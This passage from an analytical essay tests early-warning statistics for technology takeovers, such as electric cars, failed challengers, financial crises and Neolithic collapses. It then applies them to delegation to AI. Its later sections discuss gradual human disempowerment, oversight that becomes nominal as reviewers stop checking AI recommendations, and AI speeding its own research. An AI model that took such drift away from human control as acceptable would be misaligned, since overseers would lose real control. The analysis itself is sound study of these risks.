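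The objection is largely right about single signs, especially political ones. A combination of signs does better. In 1988 the Swedish evidence was mixed, because political support had gone but profits and a working technology remained. But an analyst would need a rule for weighing the signs, and it's easy to invent one that fits Sweden after the fact.

A fairer test would choose industries that came under pressure, whether or not they later declined. One researcher would collect documents from before a fixed date and remove the names, and others would judge the documents without knowing the outcome. This is difficult with British coal, which most experts would recognise, but it could work for little-known industries in several countries.

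Mey and colleagues judged German solar power as it stood in 2000 with two decades of hindsight, so that verdict is weak evidence for their method. They also expect solar power to tip in Germany within a decade and electric cars to tip only after 2035. These forecasts are much better tests because the outcomes are not yet known, provided that someone defines in advance what would count as tipping.

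## How to score the statistics across cases

Early-warning statistics need testing on technologies that survived as well as those that were replaced. If variance rose before nine out of ten takeovers but also rose in nine out of ten decades without one, an analyst can't use a rise to predict a takeover. A fair score therefore includes both the *hit rate*, which is the proportion of tipping markets in which the statistics rose beforehand, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the proportion of other markets in which they rose anyway.

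### Challengers that failed

The most useful markets for measuring false alarms are those where a new technology gained ground but failed to take over. American factories built about 1,600 electric cars in 1900, more than a third of that year's output, yet petrol cars had almost the whole market two decades later. New Zealand's government subsidised the conversion of cars to compressed natural gas after the oil shocks of the 1970s. By the mid-1980s roughly one car in ten ran on gas, but drivers went back to petrol when the subsidies ended and oil became cheaper. Diesel reached about 6% of new American car sales in 1981 and then almost vanished.

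In 1983, New Zealand's gas cars would have looked much like the start of a takeover. Failed takeovers like this seldom appear in lists of substitutions, because people usually compile those lists from the technologies that won. Lenton and colleagues cite the switch from horses to cars and Norway's switch to electric cars as precedents for a tipping point in British electric cars. To estimate how often similar markets fail to tip, an analyst would also have to count the gas cars and the diesels.

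A failed challenger is an imperfect control, though. Expensive oil may have weakened petrol's dominance in New Zealand before cheap oil restored it. If the statistics rose there, they may have correctly measured a loss of stability, even though anyone using them to predict a takeover would have been wrong. The comparison should also include periods when petrol cars had no serious rival, such as the 1960s.

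### Choosing cases because they collapsed

Leaving out the failures hides false alarms, and choosing cases by their outcome can create new ones. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the problem to a Californian trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. But among 24 million people, odds of 1 in 12 million would produce about two matches by chance, so a match alone leaves plenty of doubt. The state's supreme court reversed the verdict in 1968. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent.

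A stable system very rarely collapses by chance, but a researcher who searches history for collapses will select the cases where one did. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population never lost stability and any warning would be false. In 266 runs, the population fell below the threshold by chance alone. They cut each record just before the collapse and computed Kendall's τ for variance and autocorrelation in the usual way. These statistics were more likely to rise in those records than in runs not selected for collapse.

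When this population falls well below its usual size, it normally recovers. It collapsed only in the runs where it kept falling for several observations in a row. Each value then resembled the one before, and the last windows contained an unusually large deviation, so both statistics could rise even though the population's tendency to return to its usual size had not weakened.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that these warnings shouldn't count as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because recovery was still more likely than collapse when the warning came. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to any unusually large excursion, including those that end in recovery. Cutting the records earlier would remove the excursion, but in real data nobody knows where it began, and an earlier cut would also weaken a genuine warning. Boettiger and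 Hastings had more success fitting a model of a system that approaches a threshold. They found no such approach in any of the 266 runs, though they don't claim that this method is immune to the bias.

Technology takeovers rarely happen purely by chance, so the bias is probably smaller for markets. It still matters if researchers choose markets because the incumbent's share plunged. A run of fuel crises shortly before the plunge could raise both statistics, and the sample would leave out markets that went through the same crises without a plunge.

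### The five car markets

The best available tally comes from the five national car markets in Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023). If we count the four markets with an abrupt change in 2020 as having tipped, the score is three hits (Britain, France and China), one miss (Germany) and no false alarms, since neither statistic rose in the United States.

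Suppose the statistics had nothing to do with tipping, and three rises fell at random among the five markets. Of the ten ways to choose three markets from five, four leave out the United States, so the tally would look this good 40% of the time.

A clear rise in Germany would not have made the result strong evidence. There are five ways to choose four markets from five, and one of them leaves out the United States, so even a perfect score would come up by chance 20% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to larger samples.

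| Markets that tipped | Markets that did not | Result | Chance of doing at least this well if the same number of rises fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 hits, no false alarms | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 hits, no false alarms | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 hits, no false alarms | 7% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 hits, no false alarms | 1.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 7 hits, 2 false alarms | 3.5% |

Three more markets that didn't tip would have strengthened the study far more than a better result in Germany.

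The peer-reviewed version, *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2025), analyses Germany, Britain and France as one market, so the tally no longer includes Germany's missing rise. Europe and China have the rises and the United States doesn't, which would happen by chance one time in three.

The paper also uses rising autocorrelation as one of its four criteria for a tipping point, alongside shifts in market share, costs and the range of models on sale. A market where autocorrelation stayed flat would not meet the definition, so it could never count as a missed warning. Mercure and colleagues write that the American data met every criterion except this one. Elsewhere they say that the American market had no abrupt fall in the share of conventional cars. That would be an independent reason to think the market didn't tip, but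 it seems inconsistent with the claim that it met the market share criterion.

### What an alarm is worth when tipping is rare

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms if few markets tip. Suppose the statistics have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and that 50 of 1,000 markets will tip in the next ten years. The statistics will give 40 correct alarms from those 50 markets and 190 false ones from the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17%, are correct.

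| Markets that tip within ten years | Correct alarms per 1,000 markets | False alarms per 1,000 markets | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

A study that compares equal numbers of tipped and untipped markets matches the top row, so its alarms will look far more reliable than they would in everyday use. Nobody knows which row fits new technologies, partly because failures are poorly recorded.

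An alarm that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose a company could spend £1 million preparing to build chargers, and would earn £10 million from doing so if the market tipped. At a 5% chance of tipping, the expected return is only £500,000. If an alarm raises the chance to 17%, the expected return rises to £1.7 million, so the company should prepare, even though it will usually waste the money.

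### Tests on finance and ancient societies

About 12% of the 229 empirical papers that Dakos and colleagues reviewed came from the social sciences, and none of these reported that the warnings had failed, but the financial evidence is less encouraging.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, examined four stock market crises, using the 200 and the 500 trading days before each decline. For 2008 they added two measures of stress, the TED spread (the gap between the interest rates on bank loans and on American government debt) and the VIX (how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate). To see what trends chance could produce, they made 1,000 artificial histories for each series by drawing daily price changes at random. The table gives their results for lag-1 autocorrelation.

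| Crisis and series | τ, 200 days | p-value | τ, 500 days | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, American shares | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.84 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hong Kong shares | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, technology shares | −0.67 | 0.90 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 crisis, American shares | −0.64 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.38 | 0.70 |
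| 2008 crisis, VIX | −0.60 | 0.87 | −0.51 | 0.83 |

Diks and colleagues found that autocorrelation fell more often than it rose. The only significant rise came before Black Monday, and it became a fall when they used the longer record. They ran 36 tests, including those for standard deviation and a measure of nonlinear dependence, so chance alone should produce about two significant results at the 5% level. They found two, and showed that one was an artefact of a short burst of large fluctuations.

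These results don't rule out slowing down in markets for cars or cameras, because share prices have no steady level to return to. Diks and colleagues also suggest that investors who see a warning may bring the crisis forward. They note that Guttal and colleagues, by contrast, found that standard deviation rose before financial crises when measured over windows of about two years.

In *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions in time series data*, Wen, Ciamarra and Cheong (2018) argued that negative results can come from observations that are too infrequent. They used high-frequency records of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the yen, and counted a warning only when three indicators rose together. The warnings were reliable only when the interval between observations was shorter than the transition. Their design is better than a list of famous crashes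 because they compared all periods with warnings against all periods followed by large movements.

Archaeologists have found more support for the statistics, but mostly in societies they already knew had collapsed. *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) reported that autocorrelation and variance both rose in seven of nine regions. If both rose half the time even without a collapse, there would be a 9% chance of both rising in at least seven of nine regions. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the false-alarm rate, which is unknown.

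Researchers estimate Neolithic populations by adding up radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* supports this assumption by comparing the dates with the ages of skeletons in cemeteries, and finds a statistically significant collapse in the radiocarbon record. But each radiocarbon date covers a range of possible years, often a century or more, so the estimates for neighbouring years share much of the same evidence. This inflates autocorrelation, as rolling totals do.

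Tree rings are far more precise, because they can give the exact year a tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* uses yearly counts of felling dates from sites in what is now the American Southwest. The researchers located the collapses in building activity by eye, which gave them six series, and computed the statistics in 60-year windows. They found signs of slowing down before the collapses.

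Growth in the number of dated timbers could produce the same pattern. Suppose building activity fluctuates by 20% around its average with an autocorrelation of 0.7, and the surviving timbers are a random sample of it. When the average is 10 dates a year, sampling noise hides most of the autocorrelation, and the measured value is 0.20. At 40 dates a year it is 0.43, and the variance is seven times as large. Both statistics rise even though the society recovers from shocks as fast as before. A convincing test would need to show that the observed rises are larger than these, and that they don't occur in building booms that levelled off peacefully.

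*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* covers more than 2,500 dwellings in the same part of America, but only a few time periods, so its data can't show year-to-year fluctuations.

Epilepsy research offers a better model for scoring, because long brain recordings contain many hours without a seizure. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) studied 105 seizures in 28 people. They measured how often the statistics rose before a seizure and how often they rose at other times, compared the results with artificial series, and found no evidence of critical slowing down.

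### A fair test on technology takeovers

A fair test would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to whether they took over. It could include every new type of car, heating system and telephone that reached 1% of sales in any of 30 countries since 1980. New Zealand's natural-gas cars would then have to meet the same threshold as Norway's electric ones, and one rule would set the cut-off date for every case.

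One group of researchers would sort the cases into takeovers that tipped, gradual takeovers and failures without seeing the statistics, using evidence such as what happened when support ended. Another group would compute the statistics without knowing the names or outcomes of the cases. Flat statistics before a gradual takeover would not count as a miss. Markets that share the same laws and manufacturers, such as those in the EU, would count as one case.

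Each market that tipped should be matched with one that did not tip but has a record of similar length and frequency and a similar share at the cut-off. If the markets that tipped had monthly data and the others had only annual data, the test might detect the difference in record-keeping. The comparison series would have to imitate a smooth takeover, with fluctuations that grow with the share.

The researchers would also publish their definition of an alarm before they began. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* notes that most published studies find little consistency between signals, so researchers who chose a signal afterward could pick one that happened to work. If variance and autocorrelation each gave a false alarm 5% of the time, independently, accepting either would raise the rate to almost 10%, while requiring both would cut it to 0.25%.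 Ten independent yearly checks at 5% each would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Real checks would share data, so the figure would be lower, but the test should still repeat them as often as a government or investor would check.

The results should include hits, false alarms and the uncertainty in both. With two false alarms in ten markets, the true false-alarm rate could be from 2.5% to 56% (95% confidence interval). If 5% of markets tip and the hit rate is 70%, the chance that an alarm is correct could then be from 6% to 60%. Ten false alarms in 50 markets would narrow the false-alarm range to 10% to 34%. Researchers should also check whether the statistics improve on a simple comparison of prices.

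Few historical series are good enough for this, and experts will recognise many of the markets even without their names. A forward-looking test would avoid both problems. Researchers could take the countries where electric cars still have less than 1% of sales, collect monthly registrations, and publish a verdict for each country now. Ten years later they would count the hits and false alarms, and list separately any market that a sudden ban or subsidy had shifted.

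## What carries over to delegation to AI

Nobody can yet check whether a warning about delegation to AI was right, because nobody knows how that delegation will end. The earlier takeovers are a guide only if AI resembles them in the ways that affect the statistics. One clear difference is that a firm that replaced its horses with a truck still decided where the truck went, while a firm that lets an AI system choose its suppliers hands over part of the decision-making.

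### The concern about gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their own institutions without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate.

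If AI systems do more of the work people do now, institutions need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on taxing them. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in another. Firms that profit from AI can lobby for looser rules, which let them replace more workers. If the state responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state for money when it no longer depends on their taxes.

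Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible". That would make it a tipping point even under the strict definition, but they don't show where the threshold lies. They list thresholds, early-warning indicators and the history of similar transitions as subjects for research. They also include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse shortly before it has taken them all, so someone who watched only wages would feel reassured until very late.

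### Steady engines and sudden replacement

In *Horses*, a five-minute talk from 2025, Andy Jones says that engines improved by 20% a decade for two centuries, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, compares this with his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Claude began answering some of them that December, and within six months Jones was getting 80% fewer questions.

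The history is less regular than that. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, puts the efficiency of steam engines at 0.5% around 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900. Efficiency therefore grew by 32% to 38% a decade until 1850 and by 15% a decade after that. The decline of horses also started earlier and lasted longer than Jones's dates imply. Most had left the roads by 1930, but horses still outnumbered tractors on farms in the early 1950s.

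Jones's other example, chess, shows more clearly why steady progress can look sudden. He says computers gained 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Elo is a log-odds scale, so every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, if a draw counts as half a win. At 50 points a year, a computer goes from scoring 10% against a grandmaster to 90% in about 15 years (Jones says ten). Its score follows a Fisher–Pry curve with α at 0.29. This process involves no feedback or threshold, so there would be no critical slowing down before the rise.

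The same is true if firms switch when AI becomes cheap enough. In the earlier model, where users differ in what they will pay, the takeover took 12 years when the price fell by 10% a year. If the price halves every year, the same users switch in less than two years. The horse comparison is therefore a reason to expect a fast takeover, but not tipping.

Jones's workplace also shows how new demand can inflate a newcomer's share. Claude was soon answering 30,000 questions a month. Even if people had kept answering their 4,000 a month, Claude's share would have been 88%. New traffic similarly accounts for most of the rise in cars' share of road vehicles. The drop in questions to people is better evidence than Claude's share that Claude replaced them.

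*Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that horses kept finding new work for a long time. Canals made them far more productive, and when railways took over long journeys, horses got other jobs. This ended only when the internal combustion engine could replace them almost everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same for people, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may compete in nearly all mental work.

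Tabarrok (2025) claims that human labour will keep its value, and *What About The Horses?* takes up the objection that horses' labour did not. The dispute is over comparative advantage, the principle that even if machines are better at everything, it can be profitable to leave some tasks to people and use the machines where their lead is greatest. But horses had a comparative advantage too. If a horse's remaining work is worth £2 a day and its keep costs £3, the owner won't buy another horse, even though the work is useful. Human wages could likewise fall below the cost of living. Unlike horses, however, people can own the machines or vote for a share of their output.

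### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from building products, which is slower, and from changing how people use them, which is slower still. Electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

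They see similar limits on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. They expect regulation and testing to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also think people will spend more of their working time specifying and checking what AI does, partly because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense.

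*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the evidence on diffusion as mixed. People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity, but its effects on the whole economy have not yet appeared. That could mean firms are integrating AI slowly, or that the gains are still to come.

Slow diffusion would not disprove Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is about a gradual loss of control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The two camps disagree about whether people would keep control while AI spreads over decades. A slow takeover would be better for analysts because it would leave time to collect a longer record.

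### Software, updates and a newcomer that keeps changing

The owner of a new sailing ship had good reason to keep it at sea for twenty years. A firm using AI software has no such stock to wear out, so it can start delegating a task one day and stop the next. This flexibility does not by itself make tipping more likely, but it should make critical slowing down easier to detect, because use can respond to a shock within days.

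Human skill is the slow-moving stock. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for tasks that AI may soon do. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims assessors, loses 10% of them a year and stops hiring. After seven years it has 48, and new hires would need years of practice. Going back to human assessors gets harder every year, as going back to coal did once owners had demolished their power stations. If the shortage also leads the insurer to delegate more claims to AI, this feedback makes tipping more likely.

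Unlike cars, AI can also change for every user at once through a single update. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason for longer before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply.

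An update like this can carry a market past a critical mass without any slowing down beforehand. Such updates also dominate the variance in the average share of decisions that firms delegate. Suppose 10,000 firms each delegate a share that fluctuates by 10 percentage points, independently of the others. The average then fluctuates by only 0.1 points. If shared updates caused half of each firm's variance, the average would fluctuate by about 7 points, although no firm had become less stable. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn that "deployment is not diffusion", since people can ignore a new feature. But that offers less protection when an update changes what happens by default.

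Cars and digital cameras improved during their takeovers, but AI systems also gain new uses. One that drafts letters this year may negotiate with suppliers next year, so "the share of work delegated to AI" can mean different things at the start and end of a record. If an office needs a year to recover halfway from a shock and a new model arrives every six months, the office never settles near a stable state. This makes slowing down harder to detect, but doesn't by itself make tipping more likely.

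### Staying in charge on paper

It is harder to tell whether an AI system has taken over a decision than whether a horse pulled a cart, because a person can keep the right to decide while the AI makes the decision in practice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue and politicians still sign laws, but rely on AI to draft and interpret them and to advise on which ones to pass.

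Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about control, but they partly agree. They argue that if a person must approve every action of an AI system, usually either the person starts approving actions without really checking them or a competitor with fewer checks wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, and automatic limits that stop a system when something goes wrong.

Suppose a bank's loan officer reviews 1,000 AI recommendations a month. In the first year she overrules 100 a month, and in the third year she overrules five. Officially, she makes every decision in both years. The drop could mean that the system has improved or that she has stopped checking. The bank could find out by planting deliberate errors among the recommendations. If she catches 90% of them in the first year and 30% in the third, real control has moved to the system.

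Slowing down is harder to see in delegation to AI, because the usual records don't measure what is changing. Tipping may also become more likely, because an officer who rarely checks the system gets worse at checking it, which gives her more reason to defer to it.

### When the displaced can vote

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedbacks that make matters worse. People who lose work or status can organise, strike and vote, and he expects serious conflict over AI rather than quiet surrender. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China, whose laws and labour markets differ, to follow different paths. The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and protest but argue that firms would have strong reasons to evade the rules and that AI surveillance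 could make protest ineffective.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Let f be the share of decisions that AI makes, a the strength of the competitive pressure to delegate, and h the strength of resistance. If resistance grows as more people feel the effects, then

df/dt = f(1−f)(a − hf).

If resistance instead depends on the leverage people still have, through their work and their taxes, it shrinks as delegation spreads:

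df/dt = f(1−f)(a − h(1−f)).

Suppose a is 0.3 per year and h is 0.4. In the first equation, AI's share settles at a/h, or 75%, from any starting point above zero. The second, the critical-mass equation, has a threshold at 1 − a/h, or 25%. If AI's share starts below that threshold, delegation dies out, and if it starts above, AI ends up making every decision. Jedlička's account resembles the first equation, and Kulveit and colleagues' resembles the second.

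History offers some support to each. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s mostly had short-lived effects. American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, had skills that studios still needed. These cases fit the idea that resistance depends on leverage, but they are too few and too different to settle the matter.

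Even if the second equation is right, the statistics would probably give no usable warning. As *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.36, the threshold falls from 25% to 10%, and the time for half of a disturbance to fade grows from about 7 years to 17. An analyst would need centuries of data to detect this slowdown. Jedlička adds that people may react to what they expect AI to do, so a political change could also come without any warning from the statistics.

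### AI that speeds its own development

AI systems already do part of AI research, whereas better engines were little help in designing the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come when Claude's share was already high.

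This makes tipping more likely if each improvement leads to another at least as large, which is also the condition for solar panels and their falling cost. It also makes slowing down harder to detect, because conditions would change faster while the record stayed short. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that laws, testing and habits would still limit the effects of AI, however quickly it improved. Their guide also says that the field is nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and admits that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to do so. Anthropic's figure makes it harder to defend the claim that self-improving AI is nowhere close, but a company's estimate of its own research is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

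### How fast AI use is growing

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023, when 3.7% said they used it. The share was about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), and the share that answered yes jumped to about 18%. It was between 17% and 20% from December to May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In August the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that it had gone from 18% to 22% in eight months.

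Google said AI wrote a quarter of its new code in October 2024, half of it about a year later, and three quarters in April 2026. Anthropic put the share of its research led by Claude at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these published shares and are not the organisations' forecasts.

| Series | Change in share | Time taken | Rise in log-odds per year | Takeover time this would imply |
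|---|---|---|---|---|
| American firms, old question | 3.7% to about 10% | Just over 2 years | 0.5 | Nearly 9 years |
| American firms, new question | 18% to 22% | 8 months | 0.38 | 12 years |
| Google's new code | 25% to 50% | About 12 months | 1.1 | 4 years |
| Google's new code | 50% to 75% | About 6 months | 2.2 | 2 years |
| Anthropic's research | Under 1% to 26% | 6 months | At least 7.1 | Less than 8 months |

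AI can probably take over work most easily at AI companies, because their staff build the tools and much of the work is software. The national figures are a better guide to the whole economy, but they are imprecise. If 18% and 22% are each rounded to the nearest percent, the takeover time could be from 9 to 16 years.

Google's log-odds rose by the same amount in each period, but the second rise took half as long. Either a fixed critical mass of 8% or a better coding model that arrived in the meantime would produce exactly this acceleration, and three numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led, which the company acknowledges is a weakness of its figure.

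Firms' own plans have so far predicted AI adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve reports that early in 2025 about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that adoption in June was in line with this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that around the turn of 2026, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using it within six months. The share reached that level by August, at most a month or two late. Two successful predictions are limited evidence, but a survey of plans is simpler than a test of fluctuations and gives more information about timing.

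### Why none of these series can support the test

The Census series starts too late, because firms' use of AI was already at 3.7% in the first survey and a rule that ends the record at 1% leaves no observations. An analyst who ignored the rule would have only about 55 values before the question changed, too few to detect even a large rise in autocorrelation reliably. Google has given three figures and Anthropic two. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes Jones's chart as showing monthly counts for about a year in one workplace, with Claude's answers rising sharply only a few months after the chart begins.

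Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against reading the jump in November 2025 as growth. The jump would also distort the early-warning statistics. If an analyst joined the data from the two versions of the question and took a window with 20 values at 10% followed by 20 at 18%, the change of question alone would produce a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.93 before any trend is removed.

Other surveys show how much of the movement may be noise. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that, by its own estimate from the Census data, the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped by a point to 11%. It also cites a survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues in which workplace use of generative AI fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Another survey found that daily use at work barely changed over a year, going from 12.1% to 12.6%. If a dip were real,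 an analyst could measure how long use took to recover, but a dip in one survey may only reflect who happened to answer.

Survey estimates of the level of AI adoption also differ greatly. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares firms with individuals. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports results from the US Chamber of Commerce, and @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) ("Doesn't AI raise productivity?") describes a survey of executives for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers graduates of a Goldman Sachs business course.

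| Who answered in the United States | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, Census Bureau | Around the turn of 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | Around the turn of 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals, about generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Small firms, US Chamber of Commerce | 2026 | 66% |
| Executives, about any kind of AI in their firm | Around the turn of 2026 | 78% |
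| Small-business owners who took the Goldman Sachs course | August 2026 | 86% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap between 18% and 78% equals more than five years of growth at the old Census rate. An analyst who combined different surveys into one series would mostly measure the differences between their questions.

Like the American telephone survey, these series record almost nothing from the time when people made nearly all the decisions. A firm's own logs could contain thousands of daily observations, but most would show how staff respond to a busy week or a software fault, not whether the firm's commitment to human judgement was weakening.

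### Use is not authority

A firm counts as a user of AI whether its staff ask a chatbot to correct their spelling or let it set prices. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey in which half of workers at small firms used AI, but only 6% of those users, or about 3% of all the workers, automated work with minimal human involvement. The executives in the National Bureau's four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. More than 90% of firms in that survey said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years.

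The Goldman Sachs survey shows the same gap. Although 86% of the owners used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 18% of the users had AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. How owners use AI may matter more than how many use it. Among owners who used AI, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, which brings AI closer to decisions even if the owner still makes them.

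Counting decisions can also mislead, because some decisions involve far more money than others. Suppose a company makes 10,000 routine purchases of £100 each and one investment of £1 million. If AI handles only the purchases, it makes 99.99% of the decisions but controls half of the money. If the chief executive simply follows AI's advice on the investment, control of half of the money passes to AI after perhaps an hour of use, and no adoption survey would detect the change.

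Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that track authority more closely, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor plan a different warning system, which would report when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. Like a comparison of coal and gas prices, it would show when a switch had become possible, but not whether people could reverse it.

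Service failures could provide evidence of whether a firm can still go back to working without AI. When an AI system is unavailable for a day, the firm has to return the work to its staff or stop. If the staff can still do the work well each time, the firm can still go back. If each failure leaves more work undone than the one before, without lasting longer, the firm is losing that ability. Many firms could start keeping this record now, since it needs only the date and length of each failure and the amount of work completed.
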